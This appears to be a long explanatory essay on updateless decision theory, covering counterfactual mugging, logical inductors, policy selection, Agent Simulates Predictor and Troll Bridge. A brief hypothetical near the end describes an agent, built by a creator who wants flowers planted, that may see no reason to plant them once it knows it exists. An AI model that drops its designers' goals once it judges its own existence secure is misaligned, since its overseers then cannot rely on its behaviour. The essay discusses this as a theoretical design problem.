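A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 supports updateful reasoning. As *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) explains, the theorem assumes that an agent is offered free evidence, knows which decision it will face afterwards, and knows that it will condition on the evidence and then maximise expected utility. Under these assumptions, the agent currently expects to do at least as well by taking the evidence as by refusing it.

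The proof compares two sums. Let e range over the possible findings, and let V(e, a) be the expected utility of action a if the finding is e. The best the agent can do without looking and by looking first are:

- Without looking: the maximum over a of Σ P(e) · V(e, a).
- Looking first: Σ P(e) · (the maximum over a of V(e, a)).

The second sum cannot be smaller than the first, because in it the agent can use the best action for each finding instead of one action throughout. An example that Pettigrew uses for another purpose shows the gain. A patient has one illness with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.6. One medicine yields utilities of 9 and 3 for the two illnesses, and the other yields 0 and 10. Without further evidence the second medicine is better, with an expected utility of 6 against 5.4. A free and perfect test would raise the expected utility to 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 =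 9.6.

But V(e, a) has to be the same number in both sums. It may depend on the finding and the action taken, but not on whether the agent looked or on what it would have done after a different finding. Counterfactual mugging breaks this condition. Suppose the agent can give Omega a binding answer before hearing how the coin fell, and treats Omega's prediction as depending on that answer. It then agrees to pay. If it hears the result first and updates, it refuses on tails. The free information therefore lowers its average payoff by 4,950 dollars, even though it has conditioned correctly and maximised expected utility.

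Information can also harm an agent when others respond to what the agent knows. Suppose a blackmailer writes only to people who open their post, since an unread threat earns nothing. A person who would give in to the threat is better off being known to throw letters away unread.

Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents protect themselves by staying ignorant. On his account, learning is reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted in that situation. An agent that learns this way never needs to avoid a fact, because knowing it doesn't break the agent's coordination with the versions of itself that would have learned something else.

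A short argument supports him. After looking, an updateless agent can still choose the policy of doing the same thing whatever it sees. If others respond only to what the agent would do, this policy is worth as much as not looking, so the best policy available after looking is worth at least as much. For example, an updateless victim would refuse a blackmailer's demand even after reading the letter, so a blackmailer who foresees this doesn't send one. Yudkowsky allows one exception, an agent that punishes others merely for having learned something. He expects this to leave the punisher worse off, though the argument doesn't guarantee it.

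Someone might expect to prefer avocado sandwiches but then find that they prefer hummus. MacAskill worries that if they acted on their prior, they would have to eat avocado. Demski replies that the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like, which is the same answer that applied to the umbrella. The sceptic can accept this, because they object in Bomb to what the agent does after it sees the bomb.

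### Bad luck or a bad choice?

Demski compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour. The loss doesn't make the bet irrational. Likewise, an agent that takes Left on seeing a bomb has followed the policy with the best odds and been extraordinarily unlucky. Demski adds that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. For Bomb, that account supplies the probabilities for judging a policy, and an agent that would take Left almost never meets the bomb.

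But the gambler has already staked the money by the time the dice land, whereas the agent in Bomb can still choose. The two cases are alike only if the agent is already bound by its policy, and whether it is bound is the point in dispute.

A commenter under MacAskill's post found an ambiguity in the case. If the simulated agent saw *no* bomb in Left, its choice shows only what the agent does when Left is empty. Taking Right on seeing a bomb then has no effect on the prediction, and UDT also says to take Right. The clash arises only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, because then the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. A person who cares only about themselves might reason that if they are in a simulation that is about to end, their choice doesn't matter, and if they are real, they should avoid the bomb. UDT cannot represent this reasoning, because it assigns utilities to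 whole histories of the world without marking which person in the history is "me".

Another commenter replied that even this selfish person would want to commit to choosing Left before opening their eyes. The first agreed, but pointed out that the person had not made that commitment.

### Advice about commitment

The two sides of that exchange may be compatible. Perhaps updateless theories describe which commitments are worth making, while ordinary decision theory describes which actions are rational. MacAskill similarly says that FDT and its supposed rivals are playing different games. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player needs other rules to choose a move. In the same way, one can use causal decision theory to evaluate both actions and dispositions. It may be right to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma but better to be the sort of person who cooperates, at least if other people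 can tell what sort of person one is.

Other proponents of the commitment reading suggest making a single general resolution to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. This would cover situations that the person had never imagined, including Nesov's. The person could also admit that the resolution requires them to burn to death in Bomb, and that this is a terrible outcome, without having to call it the best of their options.

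The truce has limits. A causal reasoner has reason to make the resolution only for predictions it can still influence, not for those already made. A harder problem arises when the agent has to act. If the resolution makes refusal impossible, Ada has no choice left to evaluate. If she can still refuse, she needs a reason not to, and the sceptic will say she has none. Designers who can fix an agent's behaviour in advance may not care about this problem, but Ada can't ignore it, because she is deliberating after the toss.

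### Would an agent keep its own decision theory?

Defenders of updatelessness make a more ambitious argument, based on which decision theory an agent would choose for itself. Before the toss, an updateful agent that considers how its choice affects Omega's prediction would choose to use an updateless theory when Omega arrives. So would the sophisticated chooser, even though it is consistent. An updateless agent would keep the theory it has. Demski thinks that agents using causal or evidential decision theory would choose to replace it, and that this counts against both theories.

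Brian Skyrms discussed in 1982 whether a decision theory should recommend itself, and Pettigrew argues that a theory that doesn't cannot be correct. If it were correct, every verdict it gives about what is permissible would be true, including its verdict that using it is impermissible. But Pettigrew says it can't be impermissible for an ideal agent to choose by the true account of what is permissible. He then shows that ordinary expected utility theory meets this requirement. In each decision the agent might face, the option with the highest expected utility is at least as good, by the agent's own probabilities, as the option any other theory would pick, so the same holds on average across all those decisions. Buchak's theory, which lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, does not always meet the requirement, because a strongly risk-averse agent can prefer that a less cautious version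 of itself make its future decisions.

The proof for expected utility theory covers only cases where the state of the world does not depend on the option chosen, and Pettigrew leaves causal and evidential decision theory for later work. Neither the proof nor Good's theorem covers Omega's game, because what the agent would do on tails affects what it receives on heads. In such a game, using a theory can have effects beyond those of the options it picks.

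If such effects count, the test is very hard to pass. Schwarz and MacAskill both imagine a world where followers of FDT are punished. Anyone there who could choose their decision theory would avoid FDT, and a similar world would give people reason to avoid any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude these cases by restricting their claim to "fair" problems, but Schwarz objects that nobody has an independent definition of fairness on which FDT always does best.

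A defender of ordinary decision theory could also say that the updateful agent merely wishes it had a contract. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) argued that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents that cannot bind themselves, that does not count against the rule. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) rejects that claim. If Meacham is right, needing a contract does count against the updateful agent, because the resolute agent in the table gets $1,000 more by doing without one.

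Even so, the self-endorsement argument assumes part of what it needs to prove. The argument relies on the answer the agent gives before the toss. Asked again after tails, the updateful agent recommends its present theory, because switching to an updateless one would cost it 100 dollars and bring it nothing. The argument assumes that the earlier answer overrides this better informed one, which is what the sceptic disputes. It is more persuasive for an agent that really is choosing how to make its later decisions, since that agent doesn't yet know the relevant facts and has no better informed answer to overrule.

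Even that agent would choose to set aside only what it learns after switching theories, because it picks the new theory using everything it knows at the time. If it already knows that a coin fell tails, it will not adopt a rule that makes it pay on that coin. In the notation used earlier, its S is whatever it knew when it switched.

The test also cannot show which of two agents is better when both are already updateless, but to different degrees. In the game where Omega and No-mega are equally likely to arrive, an agent that conditions only on the set-up refuses to pay, while an agent that also conditions on Omega's arrival pays. Each agent's policy is better by its own probabilities, so each would choose to keep its own scope.

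## What goes wrong when an agent sets aside too much?

The more knowledge an agent sets aside, the harder it becomes to find the best policy. The agent also has to rely more on its prior, which may be wrong, and less on what it has learned since. These are problems for an agent that accepts updatelessness, which might want to set aside everything it knows in case some of it would spoil a plan.

### The number of policies

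If an agent sets aside n yes-or-no facts, it has 2ⁿ situations to plan for. With two actions available in each situation, there are 2^(2ⁿ) policies. The table shows how long a computer would take to check them all at a billion policies per second.

| Facts set aside | Situations | Policies | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Under a second |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | Under a second |
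| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion | About 4 seconds |
| 6 | 64 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 585 years |
| 7 | 128 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

*UDT1.01*, a series of forum posts about making UDT practical to run on a computer, gives a more general formula. Suppose an agent makes one of k possible observations at each of t steps and responds each time with one of m actions. It must plan for roughly kᵗ histories, so it has roughly m^(kᵗ) policies to compare.

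A cleverer search doesn't help in general. For any policy, there is a possible world that rewards an agent for following that policy exactly and punishes any departure from it. In such a world, an agent that had set aside five facts could check four billion policies, find them all equally bad, and still not know which remaining policy was good. According to *UDT1.01*, earlier research on UDT stalled at about this point, and further progress needs assumptions that rule out such worlds.

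The search is easy when the agent's action in one situation doesn't affect its payoffs in others, as with the notice that Ada and Ben read. The agent then only has to compare two actions in the situation it is in, but it ends up doing what an updateful agent would do. Updatelessness is useful when situations are linked, and those links make the search harder.

The number of policies an agent has to compare depends on how many situations have such links. If its present situation is linked to only one other, it has four policies to compare, even if it has set aside ten facts and there are 1,024 situations in all. If its present situation is linked to 31 others, it has 4.3 billion. So the table shows the worst case, where every situation is linked to every other. An agent that knows where the links are can have far fewer policies to compare, but it then has to know who can predict it and how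 well. If it sets that knowledge aside too, it can't rule out any link.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* describes two simplifications. The first is to assume that the probability of each observation changes in proportion to changes in the agent's behaviour, so the agent needs to track only how its behaviour in each situation affects every other situation. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, this takes roughly two million numbers. A full description of the world would take so many that the count itself would be more than 300 digits long. The second simplification is to track only how each action affects overall expected utility, which takes roughly two thousand numbers. For example, an agent may have found that keeping secrets generally helps, without knowing which situations benefit from it. Grouping similar situations would reduce the work further, but the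 post offers no principled way to do this.

The drawback of these savings is that the simplified method can miss the best joint plan, because it improves a policy step by step only until no small change helps. Suppose two copies in different rooms each press X or Y. Both get 10 dollars if they both press X, 6 if they both press Y, and nothing if they press different buttons. A search that starts from "press Y in both rooms" and changes one room at a time will stop there, because either change reduces the payoff to nothing. Agents that want to coordinate need a way to avoid getting stuck like this.

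### Knowing too little to plan

Some policies are too long to write down. If an agent sets aside 30 yes-or-no facts, a list of what to do in each situation has more than a billion entries. With 300 facts, the list has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A short rule such as "give if the gift is worth 3" can cover many situations, but the agent needs to know enough to state it. For example, an agent that has set aside what coins are can't use the rule "pay if the coin lands tails".

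An agent that sets aside too much may also be unable to apply its preferences. Ada wants money because of what she can buy with it. If she sets aside everything she knows about how money works, she can't tell whether a policy that brings her 3 dollars is any good.

An agent has to decide how much knowledge to set aside, because a shared standpoint must include enough knowledge to be worth using. Ada and Ben could agree on a standpoint that includes none, since each can imagine it, but they couldn't use it to choose a plan.

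### Where the prior comes from

In the thought experiments, Omega explains the rules and the agent believes them, but a real agent has to find out how the world would respond to its policies. *UDT1.01* points out that UDT1.1, though called updateless, uses an enormous amount of this information. The information is in the prior from the start, and nobody explains where it came from.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* why a real agent can't just start with a good enough prior. The agent is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of even one way the world might be. They consider UDT an elegant solution to many decision problems, but one that only makes sense if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation. Real agents have to think of new possibilities as they go. If someone offers Ada a deal that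 her earlier self never conceived of, her policy may not give a sensible response.

Thinking longer before choosing a policy helps, but it also gives the agent new information. Suppose an agent spends an hour estimating how accurate Omega's predictions are and then decides to pay. If the estimate had come out below 50.5 percent, the agent would have refused. Without having planned its reaction, it has reacted to the result of a calculation much as an updateful agent reacts to an observation. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* calls such results "unplanned observations".

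The agent could try to plan for the results of its own calculations by choosing in advance what to do for each possible estimate. If the estimate can take ten values, an agent that has set aside five yes-or-no facts has 320 situations to plan for instead of 32. With two options in each situation, the number of possible policies grows from 4.3 billion to a number with 97 digits. Comparing those policies requires more calculations, and the agent hasn't planned for their results either. So it can't set everything aside and has to take the results of some of its thinking as given. If it does very little thinking first, it will probably have a poor prior.

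The game with Omega and No-mega shows what a poor prior can cost. Suppose the box no longer has a number on it, so the agent has to guess how likely No-mega is to come out. One agent sets aside who came out and guesses one half, so it refuses to pay Omega. Another conditions on Omega having come out, so it pays and needs no guess. Their average winnings depend on the true probability:

| True chance of No-mega | Sets aside who came out | Conditions on who came out |
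|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2,000 | 3,960 |
| 50 percent | 5,000 | 2,475 |

The more updateless agent does better if its guess is right. If the true chance is 20 percent, it loses almost half of what it could have won, and seeing Omega come out doesn't make it reconsider. (Whether it could learn from many such games that its guess was wrong is a separate problem.)

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 forum post, argues that updatelessness amplifies any flaws in an agent's prior. Under the strongest form of updatelessness, an agent follows the commitments it would have made before it existed, since others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. It would have to choose those commitments knowing only what pure reason can establish about the universe. The post followed a week of conversations with people who work on UDT, who disagreed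 about how far back an agent should go.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* proposes that an agent go back to its earlier beliefs, but no further than necessary. When an action affects situations the agent might have been in, it should use the beliefs it held at the last moment when it could still have made a commitment and did not yet know which situation would arise. In counterfactual mugging, that moment is just before the agent learns how the coin landed. A later self would refuse to pay, while an even earlier self would know less and would prefer to wait and commit later.

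The proposal also gives weight to the agent's present beliefs. If much more turns out to be at stake than the earlier self expected, the agent can break the plan. This protects it from some bad commitments, but it also means other agents can't rely on it completely. The post states that some confusion remains about when an agent should defer to its past self.

### What an agent gains by ignoring a fact

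Martín Soto describes a general trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An agent can fit its choice to the circumstances by letting the choice depend on a fact. Keeping the choice independent of that fact instead lets the agent coordinate with versions of itself that would have learned something different, and prevents other agents from steering it by controlling what it learns.

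Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle she has no use for. It is worth 60 dollars to every buyer, and the smallest banknote is 10 dollars. Some buyers have plenty of money, while the rest have only one 10-dollar note. All of them can predict how she will respond to an offer.

If a seller sees what each buyer has brought and takes the best deal available, she will accept 10 dollars from someone who has brought only 10. Rich buyers foresee this and leave the rest of their money at home, so she always gets 10. If she refuses anything below 50 whatever she sees, rich buyers bring 50, but she can't sell to the poor ones. Refusing low offers therefore earns her more than 10 dollars per buyer on average only if more than 20 percent of buyers are rich.

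She therefore has to estimate r to decide whether to let a buyer's offer influence her. She should be flexible if she thinks 10 percent of buyers are rich, and firm if she thinks 40 percent are. Soto argues that no rule can settle such questions for every agent regardless of its beliefs. He also thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would get stuck with bad priors.

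She would do better still if she could find out what each buyer owns, because she could then refuse 10 dollars from a rich buyer and accept it from a poor one. She would earn 50r + 10(1 − r) on average. If half the buyers are rich, that is 30 dollars, against 25 for always being firm and 10 for always being flexible. Knowing a buyer's wealth does her no harm because nobody makes themselves poor to get a cheaper bicycle, whereas buyers do choose how much cash to carry in response to her policy.

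Soto agrees with Yudkowsky that updateless agents never need to remain ignorant. His trade-off concerns the seller's earlier decision whether to let what she sees affect her price, a decision she may get wrong.

An agent with perfect foresight would avoid the trade-off, since it could adopt a policy of using a fact in some situations and ignoring it in others. In Soto's example, someone who expects to need a fact only to answer a question on a television quiz could commit to using it there and nowhere else. But real agents usually don't know which situations they will face, or which facts will matter in them.

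### Can an agent choose its scope sensibly?

Soto argues that an agent that learns everything first and then decides which facts to use faces the same problem when it makes that decision. If it uses everything it knows to decide, it has already updated on the facts it might want to set aside. If it leaves those facts out, it is being updateless and relies on a prior that they haven't corrected.

Suppose the seller sees that a buyer has brought 10 dollars and then decides whether to take this into account. Given all she now knows, she should, because 10 dollars is better than nothing. Buyers who can predict this will leave their money at home. If she decides before she looks, she has to rely on her estimate of r. Choosing the scope by some method doesn't help, because she would also have to decide which facts to use in choosing the method.

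The argument rules out a method that works for every agent, whatever its prior. It does less damage to a rough choice made by a particular agent. To decide whether to set aside a fact, an agent only has to avoid using what that fact turned out to be. It can use everything else. When Ada decides whether to set aside who the giver is, she can check her decision by asking whether she would have reached the same one if the coin had picked Ben. (She has to be careful about clues. If only the giver has the money in hand, she must set aside what is in her hand too.)

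An agent's prior may still be wrong, but some policies are good under a wide range of priors. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. A separate penalty makes it best for Bob to state his honest belief. Alice can avoid any loss on a low card by showing it. But if she always does this, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she hides one. Showing only low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs her 25 cents.

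This verdict does not depend on the odds being even. If the card is high with probability h, and Bob knows it, showing only low cards costs h on average and never showing costs h². The second is smaller whenever h lies strictly between zero and one. Other cases are more sensitive:

| Case | Policy | Better than the alternative when |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's card | Never show it | The chance of a high card is anything between 0 and 100 percent |
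| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on tails | The chance of heads is above about 1 percent |
| Ada and Ben | Give | The chance that the coin picks Ada is below 75 percent |
| Omega and No-mega | Pay Omega | The chance of No-mega is below about 33 percent |

Alice can safely set aside what her card shows even if she has only a vague idea of the odds, but in the game with No-mega, the agent needs a reasonable estimate of the odds before it sets aside who came out. An agent can work out in advance the range of odds for which setting information aside is safe, and be most cautious where a small error in its prior would change the policy.

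An agent that conditions on everything it knows has still chosen a scope, an empty one, and it does badly in counterfactual mugging. Soto accepts that the problem may be solvable for particular priors, including those that people actually have. He thinks practical solutions might even reduce it to almost nothing, though he isn't sure he is that optimistic. *UDT1.01* similarly points out that no learning method does well in every possible world, yet people often manage to learn in the one they live in.

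A rough choice is riskier when an agent makes it early. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism* considers an agent that commits itself using everything it currently knows, so that it does not have to go back to a time before it existed. But an agent that can do this as soon as it is switched on may commit while it knows almost nothing. The post suggests looking for a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed. It does not supply one, and waiting is risky if other agents commit first. Demski's policy selection, in which an early stage of reasoning decides how to use the later stages, also requires choosing how long that early stage should last.

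More thinking will improve an agent's estimate of a coin's bias or of how many buyers are rich. It may not help as much with predicting other agents that are also thinking harder. Soto compares this to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves.

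## Can an agent set aside mathematical facts, and should it?

To set aside a digit of pi, an agent needs beliefs it could have held before calculating that digit. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide such beliefs, but programs called logical inductors do.

### Beliefs as market prices

A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea through a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the inductor's probability for the statement on that day. If shares in "the trillionth digit of pi is even" cost 50 cents, the inductor gives that statement a probability of one half.

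The prices must meet one condition, which is roughly that no trader that calculates reasonably fast and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time. Suppose the market kept selling true statements of some easily recognised type for 50 cents. A trader could buy them all and collect a dollar for each, so a logical inductor has to learn the pattern and raise the price. If fast traders can find no pattern in the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. It moves to zero or one dollar once the inductor has had time to compute the digit.

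A logical inductor therefore leaves a record of its less informed states. An agent that has run one for a million days can look up the prices from day 1,000 to see what it believed before it learned most of the mathematics it now knows. But the condition on traders concerns long-run profits. As Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), it guarantees essentially nothing about how good the prices are on any early day.

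### Deciding early how to use later thoughts

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* names two obstacles to building an agent around a logical inductor. The agent has to reason sanely about actions it won't take, and it needs a workable way of being updateless about mathematics. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, offers a partial answer to both. His agent faces a numbered series of problems and can run its inductor to stage n before it acts on problem n. It proceeds as follows:

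1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, f(n), which might be the logarithm of n.
2. It uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy. Here a policy is a program that takes in the inductor's later prices and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n.
4. It feeds the prices at stage n into the policy and takes the action that comes out.

In symbols, let m = f(n), let Pₙ be the prices at stage n, let Πₙ be the set of policies on offer, and let U(x) be the utility that results from problem x. Eₘ is the expected value according to the prices at stage m. Then

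bestₙ = the p in Πₙ that maximises Eₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]

policyₙ = a random member of Πₙ if the agent is exploring, and bestₙ otherwise

A(n) = policyₙ(Pₙ),

where A(n) is the action the agent takes. Everything the inductor has worked out by stage f(n) plays the part of S in the earlier formula for updateless choice, and whatever it works out between f(n) and n is in the scope of the agent's updatelessness.

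The first line refers to a problem x rather than n itself because n may be too large for the early market to trade statements about it. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, problems 1,024 to 2,047 all share stage 10. At that stage, the agent chooses a policy for an unspecified problem in that range, and the policy can respond to the details of the actual problem when it runs.

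Exploration means the agent occasionally tries a policy at random. Without it, an agent that could take either 5 or 10 dollars might believe taking the 10 would cost it money. It would then never take the 10 or find out that it was wrong.

*Predictable Exploration*, an earlier note by Demski, explains why the timing of these experiments matters. An agent that experiments unpredictably learns only what happens when nobody predicted its action, which doesn't help when its payoff depends on what others predict. In policy selection, the inductor can't predict the experiments at stage f(n), but anyone who calculates for longer can. The agent therefore learns how predictors respond to policies they have foreseen.

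The set of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too fast, the inductor will have poor estimates for most of them, and the policy with the highest estimate will usually be overrated. Slower growth gives traders time to exploit this by betting against all the top-rated policies, which corrects the estimates. Demski thinks some rate of growth works but did not calculate it.

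One available policy is to take whichever action looks best at stage n, as an updateful agent would. The early stage can choose this policy when later knowledge does no harm. It decides how the agent will react to each fact, so it doesn't have to sort facts into those to use and those to ignore.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In the mathematical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega looks up a distant digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. An odd digit counts as tails, so Omega asks for the 100 dollars, and an even digit counts as heads.

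Suppose the digit is odd, the inductor works this out at stage 5,000, and the agent runs it to stage 1,000,000 before acting. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy at about stage 20, and if f(n) is the square root of n, it chooses at stage 1,000. If the inductor gives even odds at those stages, paying looks as good as it did before the coin toss, so the agent adopts the policy of paying and keeps it after learning the digit. If f(n) is n/10, the agent chooses at stage 100,000, when it already knows the digit is odd, so it refuses to pay.

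The agent doesn't have to be completely ignorant at the early stage. With these stakes, it will still pay if it is already 98 percent sure by then that the digit is odd.

A slower-growing f lets the agent pay even when the digit is fairly easy to calculate, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies in general. Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that pays on easy digits has to take seriously some possibilities that a little more thought would rule out.

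He gives a harder case in the comments under his *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), where Omega's coin is the question whether some large number is prime. People know many shortcuts for judging this, and it isn't clear how many an agent should use when it chooses its policy. Suppose the number has 100 digits and looks random, and that Omega pays if it is prime and asks for money if it isn't. In fact it isn't prime, but it has no small factors. With the usual stakes, the policy depends on what the agent takes into account:

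| What the agent uses | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it guesses even odds | 50 percent | 4,950 | Pay |
| How common primes of this size are | 0.43 percent | −56 | Refuse |
| Also that the number is odd | 0.87 percent | −12 | Refuse |
| Also that it isn't divisible by 3 | 1.30 percent | 32 | Pay |
| A complete test | 0 | −100 | Refuse |

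The choice changes three times, and no row is an obvious place to stop. Demski sees no clear line between being too updateless and not updateless enough.

A commenter there found a further difficulty by replacing the inductor with a search for proofs. The agent can find only short proofs and Omega can find medium ones, while settling the digit takes a long proof. When the digit is even, Omega pays if it can prove "if the digit is odd, the agent pays". The agent does pay when the digit is odd, but it does so because it can't work out what would happen if it refused, which is a poor reason. For all it can prove, the digit might be easy to settle. Omega could then prove outright that the digit is even, and the "if" statement would follow trivially for every agent, including those that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that the digit is hard to settle, and it is much too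 weak to do so.

Demski replied that a logical inductor doesn't need such a proof, since it can judge from experience that digits of this kind are hard. The commenter accepted that this might be right and suggested that the agent could spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor program. This is close to policy selection and raises the same question of how long that time should be.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

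An agent can also lose money by working out too early what another agent expects it to do. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds 100 dollars and an opaque box holds either a million or nothing. A predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. In the variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent runs its inductor to stage n, while the predictor stops at an earlier stage, g(n).

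An agent that thinks all the way to stage n and then picks the best action will work out what the predictor concluded, so it knows whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes then brings 100 dollars more either way, so it takes both. The predictor can't repeat all of the agent's thinking, but it can learn that agents of this kind take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets 100 dollars.

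Policy selection avoids this if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). At stage f(n), the agent's inductor hasn't yet worked out the predictor's conclusion, but the agent knows that the predictor has time to repeat the choice of policy and respond to it. The policy "take only the opaque box, whatever I work out later" is therefore worth a million dollars, and the agent adopts it. If the predictor stops at stage 10,000, choosing at stage 20 or 1,000 may be early enough, but choosing at stage 100,000 is too late. In the mugging, f(n) has to come before the agent can calculate the digit. Here it also has to leave the predictor enough time to follow the agent's reasoning.

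The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor fills the opaque box. If the predictor fills it whenever it is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will leave the 100 dollars in the other box, the agent can leave the 100 dollars slightly more than 95 percent of the time and take both boxes otherwise, which earns it nearly 5 dollars extra on average. If the amount in the opaque box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent does best by always leaving the 100 dollars.

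A Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs is closer to ordinary coordination than the mugging is. Suppose the stronger program calculates what the weaker one will do. If it uses that result to choose its policy, it will defect, and a partner that foresees this will defect as well. The stronger program can cooperate only if it fixes its policy while the weaker one can still follow what it is doing.

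*Predictable Exploration* explains in a comment why searching for proofs doesn't work as well here. A proof-searching agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, and late enough for the agent to have confirmed that the predictor's proofs are sound. Demski thinks no stopping point is likely to meet both conditions, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A logical inductor can learn to trust the predictor without a proof, so it probably has a suitable stopping point.

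*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes these two problems. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that commits early ends up richer in the situation it is actually in. Demski calls this "all-upside" updatelessness. In the mugging, paying benefits a version of the agent that saw something else, and the agent that pays knows this version doesn't exist. He calls this "mixed-upside". Whether paying is a good gamble depends on the prior, and it is unclear what the right prior over mathematical facts is. The case for taking one box in Agent Simulates Predictor hardly depends on the prior. Demski therefore suggests that an agent might use one mechanism that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another, with weaker guarantees, for the rest. In a later comment he reported no significant progress from splitting the problem this way.

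An agent may know some facts even at the earliest stage, so choosing its policy earlier wouldn't set them aside. Demski describes an agent whose creator wanted it to plant flowers and ran its code only after checking that it would. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. Under policy selection, it plants them if it doesn't yet know at stage f(n) whether it exists. But if its designers gave it axioms about itself or a record of its sensations from the outset, it can immediately infer that it exists and may see no reason to plant anything.

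### Troll Bridge

The method seems to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 if it stays on its side of a bridge, 10 if it crosses safely, and 0 if the bridge blows up. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring.

An agent that starts out believing that crossing is dangerous will cross only when it explores. Every time it does, the bridge blows up, so its experience supports its mistake. According to Demski's sketch, an agent with accurate initial beliefs goes wrong too, once it has thought enough. The argument runs as follows:

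1. Suppose that by stage f(n) the inductor has a proof that if the agent crosses, it gets 0.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. Either its best policy told it to, or it was exploring.
3. With that proof available, and prices that are roughly consistent by now, its best policy would tell it to stay. So it was exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores, so the agent gets 0.
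5. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, crossing does yield 0.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that crossing yields 0.
7. Once the inductor finds it, the agent stays put except when it explores.

The same theorem lets two FairBots cooperate. Here the agent ends up with 5 instead of 10, although crossing by choice would have been safe. A slower f only postpones the problem, because f(n) must keep growing and will eventually reach the stage where the proof appears.

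The sketch may not be correct. Demski had not checked it in detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment. Christiano suggested considering a market in which a trader with 90 percent of the money badly wants to cross. Demski replied that this trader would lose everything at once if prices jump to a dollar as soon as a proof appears. He acknowledged that the argument might fail if prices move towards a dollar quickly but not immediately.

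### How early should the agent choose?

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", but one that solves more problems at once than any other he knew of. It works if f(n) falls at a stage after the inductor's beliefs have become sensible but before the inductor learns the fact the agent should be updateless about. The method provides no way to find this stage or to tell whether it exists for a given problem.

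In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and immediately decide what to do about them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage. The agent would run its inductor to f(f(n)) and use those prices to decide how to use the prices at f(n), which it would then use to decide how to use those at n. If f is the base-2 logarithm and the final stage n is 1,000,000, f(n) is about 20 and f(f(n)) is about 4. The agent would then base the choice that governs all the others on prices from an inductor that has barely started.

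Demski replied that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to set aside, because mistakes in either direction are serious. An AI that sets aside too much may hand control to beings that, as far as people can tell, don't exist, while one that sets aside too little may miss a chance to coordinate with distant agents that reason as it does. Soto added that extra stages can help in particular cases. Each stage gives more protection against using harmful knowledge, but it also gives more power to an earlier and sillier chooser. Someone also still has to decide how fast f should grow, which is the same regress an agent meets whenever it tries to choose its own scope.

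In a 2023 technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, Soto, Demski and Alex Appel hoped to combine the benefits of learning mathematical facts with those of setting them aside. Their framework used logical inductors so that the agent could keep learning mathematics, and they experimented with several layers of delegation. Soto thinks the work made the trade-off look more fundamental and left the designer to choose exactly what the agent should update on.

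### Imagining that pi were different

When the digit of pi is even, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done had it been odd. This is straightforward with a coin, since the coin could have landed the other way, but the digit of pi is the same in every possible world.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 post based on a discussion with Demski, argues that the problem starts here. It considers an agent powerful enough to know the digit before the game begins. If the digit is even, the agent can adopt the policy of paying on an odd digit at no cost, because it will never see one, and Omega may reward it. If the digit is odd, the agent refuses. The agent therefore seems to get the money without ever paying.

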